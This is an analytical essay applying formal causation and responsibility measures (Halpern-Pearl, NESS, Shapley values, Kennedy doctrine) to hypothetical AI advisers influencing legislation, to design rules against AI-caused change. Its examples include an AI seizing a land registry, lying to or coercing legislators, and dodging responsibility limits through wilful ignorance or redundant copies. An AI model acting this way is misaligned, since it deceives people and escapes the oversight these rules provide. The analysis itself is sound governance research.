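Wright's test then depends on what "sufficient" means, which Halpern thinks Wright leaves undefined. Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for her death, and the drinking alone does not, so the poisoning seems to count as a cause. Wright answers that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect, which she wasn't. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking are just as sufficient without this condition, because Pamela dies either way, from the poison if she is still alive when it takes effect and from something else if she is not. And if the sufficient set needs this condition, it may also need the facts that Pamela had no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote, and it is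 unclear which further conditions could be left out.

The commission in the two-drafts case is in Claire's position. It had a draft ready, and the assembly was willing to pass it. Together, these conditions seem sufficient for the law to pass within a month. On a loose reading of NESS, the commission is therefore a cause of the law, even though it never tabled its draft.

Beckers avoids this by defining sufficiency inside a causal model. A set of conditions is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's equation produces it whenever those conditions hold, whatever values the other variables take. A necessary member of such a set is a direct NESS cause, and a condition linked to the outcome by a chain of direct NESS causes is an indirect one. D = 1 guarantees L = 1 whatever C is, so the AI's draft is a direct cause of the law. The commission's readiness could have affected the law only through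 C = 1, which didn't happen.

Beckers reports from his correspondence with Wright that Wright opposes counterfactual analyses of causation and is sceptical of accounts based on equations like these. Beckers answers that such equations can express what Wright means by a causal law, so a person can use them without accepting a counterfactual theory.

The formal NESS test has a different fault, which is that it can count an AI's inaction as a cause. Suppose the AI stays silent, the commission tables its draft a week later, and the law passes. D = 0 leads to C = 1, and C = 1 leads to L = 1, so the AI's silence is a NESS cause of the law. Beckers makes the same objection using the bottle example. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy breaks the bottle, her not throwing is a NESS cause of the shattering, which he calls unacceptable. Under this definition, the AI would cause the inheritance law whether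 it spoke or not, so nobody could use the definition to tell the AI's changes from other people's.

Under his remedy, counterfactual NESS, an act that led to the outcome along some path is a cause only if an alternative act would not have led to the same outcome along that path or a shorter one made up of variables on it. Silence led to the law along the path D, C, L. Tabling a draft would have led to the law along D, L, a shorter path made up of variables on the first, so silence is not a cause. When the AI does table its draft, the path is D, L. Silence would have led to the law only through C, which is not on that path, so tabling is a cause.

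In the settled majority, the AI's advice leads to V8 = 1. That vote and any five other yes votes are sufficient for the law, but the five alone are not. The advice is therefore a full cause under counterfactual NESS, and so is every member's vote. The table applies three of the definitions to the assembly.

| Act | But-for test | Modified Halpern–Pearl | Counterfactual NESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's advice, persuaded majority | Cause | Cause | Cause |
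| One yes vote, persuaded majority | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| AI's advice, settled majority | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| One yes vote, settled majority | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| AI's draft, two drafts | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Commission's readiness, two drafts | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

These acts are all choices between two options, but influence often comes in amounts. Halpern discusses a case from Wright in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. The larger discharge is a but-for cause. Halpern argues that, under both the NESS test and the older Halpern–Pearl definitions, whether the smaller discharge is also a cause depends on what the first defendant could have done. It is not a cause if he could only have released 15 units or none, but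 it is if he could have released 4, because the other 13 would then have made the difference. Suppose that an AI publishes 15 articles in favour of abolition and a citizens' group publishes 13, when 14 would have been enough to turn public opinion. By the same reasoning, whether the citizens helped to cause the change depends on whether the AI could have published only some of its articles.

### Two objections to the Halpern–Pearl definition

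In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), Beckers argues that even the modified Halpern–Pearl definition fails on two types of case. One is a variant of the loader example in which the second gunman fires only because the first does not. Had the loader not loaded the gun and the first gunman pulled the trigger anyway, the second would have held his fire and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him, so the loading and the first gunman's restraint are a joint cause under the modified definition. But Halpern and Pearl had said that loading a gun that nobody fires should not be a cause of the death, and Beckers sees no reason for the second gunman's motives to change that. Under counterfactual NESS, the loading is not a cause because it is not a necessary member of any sufficient set of actual conditions.

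In a political version, an AI writes a speech for a minister, who decides not to give it. Because the minister stays silent, an old campaigner speaks instead and wins the vote, as the minister would have done with the AI's speech. On the modified definition, the AI's unused speech is part of a cause of the law. Anyone enforcing a rule against causing societal change would then have to count unused drafts.

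Beckers takes his other case from Rosenberg and Glymour's review of Halpern's work. A gang leader orders his gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once, though any one shot would have been enough. If the leader had not acted, neither would the gang, so the leader is a but-for cause. For an obedient member, nothing we can hold fixed makes the death depend on his shot, and AC3 rules out a joint cause with the leader because the leader is already a cause alone. On the Halpern–Pearl definition, then, only the leader caused the death, which Rosenberg and Glymour call "a morally intolerable result". On counterfactual NESS, each member who shot is a cause.

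The gang example matters for sorting because the leader could be a person or an AI. Say a government stops recording inheritances and orders its AI to stop too, and either one stopping would have been enough to end the practice. On the modified definition, the government is the only cause. That answer may seem right for a rule about who started a change, but the order alone doesn't explain it, because if the government gives the order and leaves all the work to the AI, both are but-for causes.

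Halpern's 2015 paper predates these objections, but we can reply to both with its method of adding variables. In the gang example, we can add variables that record who shot: the leader alone, the member alone, or both. If we freeze "the leader alone" at its actual value of 0 and remove the member's shot, the victim survives in the model, so the member is a cause. In the example of the unused speech, we can add a variable for whether the AI's speech carries the vote. If we freeze it at its actual value of 0 and let the minister speak, the campaigner stays at home and the law fails. The minister's silence is now a cause by itself, so AC3 removes the AI's speech from the joint cause.

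However, this reply can make an AI's silence a Halpern–Pearl cause of a law that people wrote themselves. In the earlier case, the AI stays silent and the commission's draft becomes law. We now add a variable F for whether the assembly votes on an AI draft, and assume that the commission stands down as soon as the AI tables one. F was actually 0. If we hold F at 0 and suppose that the AI had tabled a draft, the commission stands down, the assembly votes on nothing and the law fails, so the silence counts as a cause. It is also a cause on counterfactual NESS, because a tabled draft would have affected the law through F, which is not on the path from the AI's silence. Halpern removes odd results of this kind by excluding contingencies that are less normal than what happened, such as a tabled draft on which nobody votes. The definition then depends on a judgement about what is normal as well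 as on the equations.

### Causes outside causal models

Halpern and Pass restate the modified definition without a causal model. A is a cause of B if both are true, if there is some true statement C such that B would have been false had A been false and C still true, and if no weaker statement could replace A. A is then a but-for cause of B given C. The definition requires only a theory of what would have happened otherwise, such as Lewis's, which is based on the possible worlds closest to ours. It also applies to things that ordinary causal models handle badly, including beliefs. One of the paper's examples is the claim that Alice would take a vaccine if she believed it to be effective. Much of an AI adviser's influence on a legislature would come from changing what people believe.

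The results depend on which statements C can be. If C can only be a list of facts such as BH = 0, the restated definition agrees with the 2015 one in causal models. If C can contain "or", Billy can become a cause of the shattering, because the statement "Suzy's rock missed or Billy's did" is true and stays true if Billy doesn't throw and neither rock hits. With no limit on such statements, anything true becomes a cause of the outcome.

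Billy can also count as a cause if we allow backtracking, which means letting earlier events differ when we imagine that something didn't happen. Perhaps the closest world in which Billy doesn't throw is one in which neither child throws. People often reason this way about politics. They might say that if the commission had not had a draft ready, there would have been less demand for abolition, and nobody would have asked the AI for a draft either. By that reasoning, the commission's readiness is a cause of the law in the two-drafts case. Under Halpern and Pass's definition, the user chooses whether to allow backtracking by leaving the background conditions out of C or forbid it by including them.

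In another of their examples, Bob runs out of a room where a bomb is ticking, and the bomb explodes. He could have defused it by entering a 100-digit code, which he may not have known. On the Halpern–Pearl definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion because he could have entered the right code instead. On the restated definition, with no "or" in C, whether it is a cause depends on what he would have entered. Halpern and Pass find this more reasonable, although they think the Halpern–Pearl verdict is arguably right for a one-digit code.

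An AI adviser is often in Bob's position. If its alternatives include every message it could have sent, a persuasive enough AI could probably have turned the assembly against the law with one of them. Whatever it actually said would then be a cause of the law, even in the settled majority. The assembly models avoid this only because A has just two values, recommending the law and staying silent.

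### Which verdict the rule needs

These definitions identify causes that the but-for test misses, but they don't separate human changes from AI ones. In both voting cases, the AI and the members are all causes or parts of causes. The same would be true in the case of the two drafts if the model included the votes, since the AI's text became law only because a majority supported it.

A rule could instead check whether the right people are among the causes. In the earlier example, an AI seizes the land registry and abolishes inheritance a week before the members were going to vote for abolition. By the but-for test, the seizure is not a cause. But if we hold fixed that the vote never took place and remove the seizure, inheritance survives, so the seizure is a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition. It is also a cause under counterfactual NESS. The planned vote is not a cause, for the same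 reason that Billy's throw is not. A rule against changes that have an AI among their causes but no vote of the assembly would therefore forbid the seizure and permit the AI's draft. It would also permit a law that the AI obtained by lying to the members, because votes cast under a false belief are still causes.

The verdict that the AI caused the law in the two drafts is also less certain than the table suggests. In one of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival if the model has one variable for which track the train takes. But it is a cause if each track has its own variable, because we can then hold fixed the fact that the train did not take the left one. The equations are the same for the two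 drafts, with the AI's draft in place of the right-hand track and the commission's in place of the left. Halpern again appeals to normality to avoid the unwanted verdict that flipping the switch is a cause. In the two drafts, this means deciding whether it would have been abnormal for the commission to keep its draft in the drawer when the AI had none.

Which comparison fits better depends on what the rule protects. If it protects the laws that people would have chosen, the AI's draft is like the switch, because the country ends up with the same law. If it protects people's part in making their laws, the draft is more like Suzy's throw, because the AI did what the commission would otherwise have done. A rule for preserving options gives no strong reason to object to the draft as long as the assembly could have rejected it and can still repeal the law, though neither fact is part of what makes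 the draft a cause.

An example in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* shows that it would also be unsafe to tell an AI to minimise its chance of being a cause. Two assassins each have a switch, and a bomb explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn his on. If the second turns his own on, he is a cause only if the first leaves his off, which has a probability of 40%. If the second leaves his off, the bomb explodes only if the first turns his on, which has a probability of 60%. Leaving it off would then be one of the causes, because the wiring includes a detonator that works only when the first switch is on and the second is off. The second assassin therefore minimises his chance of being a cause by turning his switch on, which guarantees the explosion. The result is the same under NESS, counterfactual NESS and the modified Halpern–Pearl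 definition.

Beckers therefore gives priority to the probability of the outcome. On his definition of responsibility, an agent whose act caused an outcome is responsible for it if, as far as the agent knew, some other act would have made the outcome less likely. The agent is also responsible if another act would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

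If the AI knew how the members were disposed and what the commission would do, it is responsible for the law in all three assembly cases. Had it stayed silent, the law would not have passed in the persuaded majority, and the AI would not have been a cause in the other two. Members who had the same knowledge and voted yes are responsible too. The definition is more informative as guidance for an AI deciding what to do. An AI that wanted to avoid responsibility for the law, and knew that the commission was ready, would leave the tabling to the commission. In the settled majority, it would also have to withhold advice from members who wanted it, even though seven votes had already decided the matter.

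## Degrees of responsibility: how much of the change was the AI's?

Even if the AI and the members all helped to cause the inheritance law, we can still ask how much each contributed. A change can be partly the AI's and partly people's, and a rule could forbid changes in which the AI's part exceeds some limit. Applying such a rule requires a number for each part, and there are several competing ways to compute one.

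### Counting changes

Chockler and Halpern start from elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of his supporters could have reversed the result. If he wins 11–0, a supporter could have reversed it only if five others had switched first. Let k be the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on a given cause. The degree of responsibility of that cause is

1/(k + 1)

and anything that is not a cause has 0. Each supporter therefore has 1 in the 6–5 election, 1/6 in the 11–0 election and 1/501 if the vote is 1001–0.

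Only changes count towards k, so holding a variable at its actual value doesn't add to it. Suzy's throw has degree 1, because the shattering depends on it once we hold fixed that Billy's rock missed. But Billy's aim was perfect, so we may think it unreasonable to imagine that he would have thrown and missed if Suzy hadn't thrown. We then have to suppose that he didn't throw, which is a change, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. The same reasoning applies to the AI's draft in the two-drafts case. Its degree is 1 if we may hold fixed that the commission tabled nothing, and 1/2 if we think that a commission with a draft ready would certainly have tabled it. The commission's readiness has degree 0, like Billy's throw.

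### The numbers for the assembly

If the model contains only the votes, each member of the settled majority (11–0) has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. Each yes voter in the persuaded majority (9–2) has 1/4, because three others would have to switch before their own vote became decisive. These figures change once the model also includes the AI's recommendation as a variable.

In the settled-majority case, the law passes 7–4 without the AI. Two of the seven settled voters would have to switch before the AI's silence could defeat it, so k = 2 and the AI's degree of responsibility is 1/3. Each settled voter's degree is also 1/3, because it takes two changes to make that voter decisive. Silencing the AI turns 11–0 into 7–4, and switching one other settled vote makes it 6–5. A persuaded voter's degree is 1/4, because it takes three changes to make him decisive. If we silence the AI but keep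 his yes vote, there are eight votes in favour, and two settled voters still have to switch.

In the persuaded majority case, the law fails without the AI, so the AI's degree of responsibility is 1. Each yes voter's degree is 1/2. To make any one yes vote decisive, we can silence the AI and hold enough of the followers' votes at yes to leave exactly six in favour. Silencing the AI is the only change that counts, because the held votes keep their actual values.

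The members behave identically in both models, but their degrees of responsibility rise when we add the AI, because silencing it removes four or five votes and counts as a single change. Every voter, including those who only did what the AI advised, is then fewer changes away from being decisive. It is odd that discovering that an AI persuaded four members should make those four more responsible.

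Chockler and Halpern noticed the same sensitivity in their own example. If a single variable represents ten of the eleven voters, the remaining voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2 instead of 1/6. They suggest giving variables different weights, and Halpern later describes a version in which the degree is 1 divided by 1 plus the total weight of the variables that have to change. If each vote has weight 1 and the recommendation's weight is the number of votes it moved, every voter returns to the figure for votes alone, 1/6 in the settled majority and 1/4 in the persuaded one. The AI keeps its 1/3 in the settled majority and its 1 in the persuaded one. Chockler and Halpern's own formula also includes the weight of the cause itself, which would raise the AI's 1/3 to 4/(4 + 2), or 2/3. Somebody has to choose the weights and the formula, and Halpern doubts that weights capture all our intuitions.

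A modeller can also lower the AI's degree of responsibility by representing it as several variables. Suppose that each of the five followers in the persuaded majority consulted a separate copy of the AI, and that the model has one variable per copy. Each copy changed one vote, and three other votes would have to change before that vote became decisive, so each copy's degree of responsibility is 1/4. The definition does not specify whether a system that runs in many copies counts as one adviser or several.

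The modified Halpern–Pearl definition needs a slightly different formula. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) defines the degree of responsibility as 1/k, where k is the number of events in the smallest suitable joint cause plus the number of variables held fixed. If a plan fails because nobody did any of its n necessary tasks, each omission has a degree of responsibility of 1/n.

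| Participant | Votes alone | With the AI, original definition | With the AI, modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled majority: the AI | – | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Settled majority: each of the 7 settled voters | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Settled majority: each of the 4 persuaded voters | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Persuaded majority: the AI | – | 1 | 1 |
| Persuaded majority: each of the 9 yes voters | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
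| Two drafts: the AI | – | 1 or 1/2 | 1/2 |

The modified definition removes much of the inflation. In the persuaded majority, the AI is a cause by itself, so it can't be part of a larger joint cause, and each voter again belongs to a group of four. But in the settled majority, the AI and any two settled voters still form a joint cause of three, so each settled voter's degree of responsibility stays at 1/3. The AI's draft has a degree of 1/2 because holding the commission's inaction fixed now lowers the degree.

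None of these columns adds up to 1. Under the original definition, the total is 11/3 for the settled majority and 5½ for the persuaded one, and the six winners of a 6–5 vote have a total of 6. Each number measures how close the outcome came to depending on one event, and an outcome can come close to depending on many events at once. Halpern says that the degree "does not act like probability at all". Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. A lone voter in a 1–0 election and a winner's supporter in a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1, although the second shares that degree with 99 other voters.

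Halpern calls the definition "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions alternatives. One is 1/2ᵏ, which falls faster and would give the AI 1/4 in the settled majority. Another counts the ways a cause could become decisive. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both can split their votes. The smaller voter's responsibility is 1/2 under the original definition, but 3/8 under this alternative, because only three of the eight ways the larger voter could have voted differently make the smaller one decisive. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the original definition qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility, while Halpern cites later experiments in which people also considered the number of ways.

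### What the AI could have expected

The figures so far assume that we know how every member would have voted in every circumstance. An AI deciding whether to speak usually doesn't know this. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame allows for this by averaging over the situations that the agent thought possible before it acted:

blame = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

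In the firing squad example, this average gives each marksman a degree of blame of 1/10. But if the marksman with the live bullets is wrongly certain that he has blanks, he is fully responsible, though he has no blame judged by his own beliefs.

Suppose the AI thinks three situations equally likely: the persuaded majority, the settled majority, and an assembly so hostile that the law will fail whatever the AI says. The AI's blame for the law's passing is then (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or 4/9. ("Blame" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that the law is bad.) If the AI later learns that it was facing the settled majority, its blame becomes 1/3.

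Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have judged blame by the agent's actual beliefs, the beliefs it should have had, or its beliefs after the event. The choice matters for an AI that is good at forecasting. If an overseer considers only the AI's actual beliefs, the AI can keep its blame uncertain by never asking how the members intend to vote. The overseer can instead consider what the AI should have believed, and so hold it to the forecast it could easily have made.

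### Dividing a fixed total

An account that divides a fixed total of blame among the agents avoids some of these oddities. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, motivate such an account with the example of 100 fishermen on a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish die. Each is nearly sure that ten others will overfish, so he does too. Judged individually, each fisherman bears almost no blame because his choice hardly changed the probability that the fish would die, yet the group is clearly to blame. Members of the settled majority who know how the others will vote are in the same position.

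Friedenberg and Halpern first assign blame to the group. The formula is

δ × (N − c)/N

where δ is how much less likely the group could have made the outcome, c is the extra cost of coordinating to do so, and N sets how much that cost matters. (They take the alternative that makes the result largest.) Fishermen with no common language have little group blame, while fishermen who could easily have agreed on a limit have a lot. By this measure, an AI that made it easier for citizens to organise would increase their joint blame for changes they failed to stop.

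Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's total using the Shapley value, a standard tool from cooperative game theory. If the participants joined one at a time in random order, each participant's share would be the average difference its arrival makes. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the probability that its arrival completes a group large enough to produce the outcome. They adopt the Shapley value because it is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable participants get equal shares, and no participant's share falls if its contribution to every group stays the same or grows.

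*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) shows how this differs from counting changes. In its example, players 1 and 3 together are responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. All three players belong to a smallest group of two, so the analogue of Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of them 1/2, ignoring the fact that player 3 is in both groups. If every responsible group must contain one of these pairs, the Shapley value is easy to work out from the six possible orders of arrival:

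- 1, 2, 3: player 3 completes the group
- 2, 1, 3: player 3 completes the group
- 1, 3, 2: player 3 completes the group
- 2, 3, 1: player 3 completes the group
- 3, 1, 2: player 1 completes the group
- 3, 2, 1: player 2 completes the group

Player 3 has 4/6 and the others have 1/6 each.

In the assembly, the players are the AI and the yes voters, and a persuaded member's vote counts only if both the member and the AI have joined. The persuaded majority has ten players, and the law needs the AI and at least six of the nine voters. The AI completes the group if it joins seventh, eighth, ninth or tenth, so its share is 4/10. The voters are interchangeable and split the remaining 6/10 equally, so each gets 1/15. The shares are the same if we ask which groups could have stopped the law instead of which could have passed it.

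In the settled majority case, the same method gives the AI 1/4 of the responsibility, each settled voter 25/308 (about 8%), and each persuaded voter 1/22 (about 5%). The persuaded voters now have smaller shares than the settled ones, which seems sensible because their votes count only together with the AI. The AI's share is less obviously right, because the law would have passed without it.

Making the shares add up to 1 also has a drawback, because each share then depends on who else is counted. Suppose we add the AI's engineers to the persuaded majority example as one more player, without whom there would be no recommendation. The AI and the engineers then get 17/55 each (about 31%), and the nine members together get 21/55 (about 38%). The AI's share falls from 40% to 31% and the total human share rises from 60% to 69%, even though the members' part of it shrinks. Under Chockler and Halpern's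 definition, the AI's degree of responsibility would stay at 1.

More recent work divides responsibility when outcomes depend partly on chance. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts this setting with that of an earlier Shapley-based scheme, which assumes deterministic outcomes, and criticises an approach based on stochastic games for not guaranteeing a fair attribution.

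### Responsibility as a change in probability

Other accounts are based on probability. In *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, Hiller and Heitzig (2021) develop a measure for problems like climate change, in which many people and governments interact and nobody knows exactly what each tonne of emissions will do. They count an act as a cause of an outcome to the degree that it raised the outcome's probability. If an AI's advice raises a law's chance of passing from 20% to 30%, the AI's responsibility for the law is 10 percentage points.

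Someone who looks back after the law has passed may want a different figure, the probability that the AI's advice made the difference. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of a cold from 20% to 30%. Once Glenn has a cold, the probability that he would have stayed well without the spraying is 1/3, because 20 of every 30 people who catch one would have caught it anyway. If a cold costs $300, the expected damage is $30 before anyone knows whether Glenn will get one, and $100 once he has. By the same arithmetic, if an AI's advice raised a law's chances from 20% to 30% and the law passed, there is a 1/3 chance that it would have failed without the advice, provided that the advice never turns anyone against the law.

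Hiller and Heitzig reject measures based on a country's share of past emissions, partly because warming can cross a threshold beyond which an ice sheet keeps melting by itself. Similarly, an AI's share of everything written about a law would be a poor measure, since the last few articles before a tipping point may matter more than hundreds of earlier ones. They also refuse to discount an act because it happened long ago, since somebody who plants a bomb with a 50-year timer is no less a cause of the explosion. What an AI taught future legislators would count in full decades later, except to the extent that its effect had faded.

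Hiller and Heitzig's most controversial choice is that they generally don't let an agent rely on how likely other people were to act. In a firing squad, each soldier can say that somebody else would almost certainly have shot the prisoner, but they don't accept that this reduces his responsibility. The AI could make the same excuse in the example of the two drafts. If it was 95% sure that the commission would table the same text, it could claim to have raised the law's chances by only 5 percentage points. If the AI can't rely on that forecast, we have to allow for the possibility that the commission would have done nothing, in which case the AI's draft raised the chances from 0 to 1.

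This closes a loophole for drafts but makes the effect of advice hard to measure. An adviser affects a law only by changing how other people are likely to vote. If we may not assign probabilities to their votes, we can't say how much the advice raised the law's chances. We could measure the effect by treating the members' reactions as part of the mechanism, like an ice sheet's response to warming. But the model would then no longer represent the members as people making a choice, and we have to establish whether they chose the law in order to apply a rule about human-initiated change.

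In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers rejects equating causation with raising the probability of an outcome, saying that this can't give sensible verdicts. The two drafts show why. If there was a 10% chance that the AI's draft would never arrive, the commission's readiness raised the law's chances from 90% to 100%, but the commission never acted and did not contribute to the law. Beckers therefore defines the degree of responsibility as a weighted sum of how much the agent's act raised the probability of the outcome, by the agent's own estimate, and how much it raised the probability that the agent would cause the outcome. Both increases are measured against the act that would have made the outcome least likely or, if several acts tie, the one among them least likely to cause it.

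Suppose the weights are w and 1 − w, and the AI knew how everybody would act. In the persuaded majority, its recommendation raised both probabilities from 0 to 1, so its degree of responsibility is 1. In the other two cases it raised only the second probability, so its degree is 1 − w. A member of the settled majority with the same knowledge also has a degree of 1 − w. An AI's degree of responsibility for changes that were coming anyway therefore depends on w, and Beckers does not specify its value.

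Beckers's degree of responsibility also depends on what agents expect of each other. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. One is known to be reliable and the other almost never shoots. The reliable one is more responsible, because he had reason to think that the victim would live if he held his fire. Beckers cites experiments in which people judged such cases the same way. Now suppose an AI always produces a draft, a human commission rarely does, and the assembly once adopts provisions found in both drafts. The AI has the higher degree, since the commission could expect the provisions to pass without its draft. As people came to rely on the AI, their degree of responsibility for what they still did themselves would fall.

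### Looking for a threshold

Suppose a rule classifies a change as AI-caused when the AI's degree of responsibility is above some limit. Under Chockler and Halpern's original definition, any limit from 1/3 up to just under 1 would separate the persuaded majority from the settled one. The but-for test makes the same distinction without a number, since an act that was needed always has degree 1.

The degree of responsibility is also a poor measure of how much the AI did. If the AI in the settled-majority case had won over only one of the four undecided members and the other three had voted no, its degree of responsibility would still be 1/3, because two of the seven settled voters would still have to switch before the AI mattered. An AI that turns a 5–6 defeat into a 6–5 victory by persuading one member has a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as an AI that all eleven members obey.

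Shapley shares do distinguish these last two cases. The AI that persuades one member has 1/7, because it and the six yes voters were all necessary. The AI that all eleven members obey has 1/2, because it completes a majority only if at least six members come before it in the ordering, which happens in half of its possible positions. But 1/2 is also the most an AI can have if it acts only through the members' votes, in this or any other assembly with an odd number of members that decides by simple majority. A rule that attributes a law to the AI only when its share is more than half would therefore never apply to a law passed by vote in such an assembly, even if the members did whatever the AI recommended.

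A lower limit, say 35%, would separate the persuaded majority (40%) from the settled majority (25%). But nothing in the theory supports 35% over 30% or 20%, and adding the engineers to the list would bring the persuaded majority below 35%. A single limit for all laws also requires comparisons across models. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* notes that Chockler and Halpern designed their measure for such comparisons, whereas its own Shapley-based value compares players within one model.

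Redundancy makes it easy to stay under a limit on each AI's degree of responsibility. The two companies' advisers that persuaded the same five followers each have degree 1/2 under the original definition. With ten such advisers, each has 1/10. Chockler and Halpern recommend low degrees in engineering, where a low degree means that a system can survive the failure of any one part. But if a rule limited each AI's degree to 1/5, ten systems could decide a vote while each stayed below the limit. American tort law often does not reduce a wrongdoer's responsibility just because somebody else also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full damages from either of them. An overseer could similarly treat the ten advisers as one, which would bring their joint degree back to 1.

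Comparing the AI's degree of responsibility with those of the people involved, instead of with a fixed limit, can produce a tie. In the persuaded majority example, the AI's degree is 1 and each voter's is 1/2. But if the AI gave its recommendation only because the speaker of the assembly asked for one, the speaker's request also has a degree of 1.

Degrees of responsibility may be more useful for ranking than for classification. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out that a responsibility value may have no meaning in itself but still rank events by causal relevance. Alechina and colleagues suggest concentrating on the agents most responsible for a failed plan when resources are limited. An auditor of AI influence could similarly start with the laws for which the AI's degree of responsibility is highest. Computing these degrees could still be slow for large causal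 models. Alechina and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete when the equations are monotone, so no known method is fast on every large example. The equations in the two voting cases are monotone because an extra yes vote never makes the law fail.

A ranking would still treat different kinds of influence alike. The equation V5 = A is the same whether the AI gave member 5 an accurate revenue forecast, flattered her or lied to her. In all three cases, the AI in the persuaded majority has a degree of responsibility of 1, or a Shapley share of 2/5. Halpern's appeal to normality could separate some of these cases. If silence is abnormal for an adviser whose job is to advise, honest advice no longer counts as a cause and has degree 0, while a lie, which is abnormal, keeps its degree of 1. The count of changes is the same for both, so the difference comes from the modeller's view of how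 an adviser ought to behave.

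## The view that a free human choice makes the change ours

Most people would call member 5's vote her own if she studied the AI's forecast and changed her mind, but not if the AI threatened to publish her medical records. A legal doctrine relies on this difference. If a person acts freely and knows what they are doing, lawyers treat the act as the cause of what follows and whatever led up to it as background. On this view, the inheritance law can be the members' own even if it would have failed without the AI.

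### Hart and Honoré's principle

The best-known statement of the doctrine is H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985). A fire needs oxygen as well as a match, but people call the match the cause and the oxygen a mere condition. Hart and Honoré thought that people treat free and deliberate human acts as special when they pick out causes. We trace a fire back to the person who lit it on purpose, and usually no further. In criminal law, they wrote, the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of responsibility, provided that the second means to exploit the situation the first created and the two are not working together. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, approved this passage in 1996.

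The doctrine matters only where the outcome depended on the earlier act. In the persuaded majority, [A ← 0](L = 0) stays true however freely the members vote, so the law still depends on the advice. A free vote "breaks the chain" only in the sense that lawyers stop counting the advice as a cause.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions under which a later human act has this effect in Anglo-American law. Lawyers developed these conditions for harms, not votes, so the right-hand column of this table adapts them to a legislator who has heard an AI's advice.

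| Condition on the later act | For a legislator |
|---|---|
| It comes after the first act and contributes significantly to the harm | She votes after the advice, and her vote counts towards the majority |
| It is independent of any motive that the first person supplied | She has her own reasons for wanting the law |
| The later actor is highly culpable, usually because he intends the harm | She intends the law to pass |
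| It is not a reflex or the product of sleep, shock or hypnosis | Rarely in doubt |
| Nobody coerces the later actor, and neither natural necessity nor legal duty forces the act | She faces no threat or emergency and has no legal duty to follow the AI |
| The later actor is a responsible agent, so not very young, insane or very drunk | She is competent to vote |

The condition about motive is the hardest to meet when an AI gives advice. If the AI's argument gave member 5 her reason for voting yes, her motive came from the AI, and on this version of the doctrine her vote would not break the causal chain. The condition about legal duty also excludes some people who appear to be making decisions. An official who signs off on a change because a statute requires her to carry out whatever the AI decides does not make a free choice.

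### The syringe and the whisky

English judges have stated the principle more broadly. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords considered when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user takes the drug freely and voluntarily, and answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." The Court of Appeal quotes this answer in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026).

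Lord Bingham, who delivered the opinion, reasoned that the criminal law generally assumes free will and lets informed adults of sound mind decide for themselves how to act. He listed exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and people who are not fully responsible for their actions, and for choices that result from duress, necessity, deception or mistake. He also quoted the academic lawyer Glanville Williams, who held that I may urge you to do something, and make it much more likely that you will, without causing you to do it in the way a stove causes water to boil, and that your choice starts a new chain of causation. This version doesn't require the motive to be independent, so it would attribute the inheritance law to the members even if the AI's arguments persuaded them.

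The exceptions for deception and mistake raise the question of how much a person has to know. Peter Farquhar died in 2015, probably from a prescribed sedative taken with whisky. Benjamin Field had pretended to be in a loving relationship with him, and Farquhar had changed his will in Field's favour. Prosecutors alleged that Field gave him the whisky intending him to die. Field denied it, but a jury convicted him of murder in 2019. Farquhar knew that he was drinking whisky but, on the prosecution's account, did not know that Field intended to kill him.

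In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. It compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to help if he gets into difficulty. The friend's secret intention makes the swim more dangerous than the swimmer believes, and the court thought that Field's intention had likewise made the drinking more dangerous than Farquhar believed. When the case returned in April 2026, the Court of Appeal (2026) held that this was a mistake. Field's secret intention did not change what Farquhar was doing, so it did not make his decision to drink an uninformed one. The court quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial.

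The prosecution appealed to the UK Supreme Court, and the issues listed in *R v Field* (2026) included whether to reconsider *Kennedy*. According to LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial*, five justices agreed with the Court of Appeal that the trial judge had misdirected the jury. Lord Leggatt said that a large amount of strong whisky is no more likely to kill somebody because another person wants it to. The swimmer still looks like a different case, since the water is more dangerous if nobody will help him.

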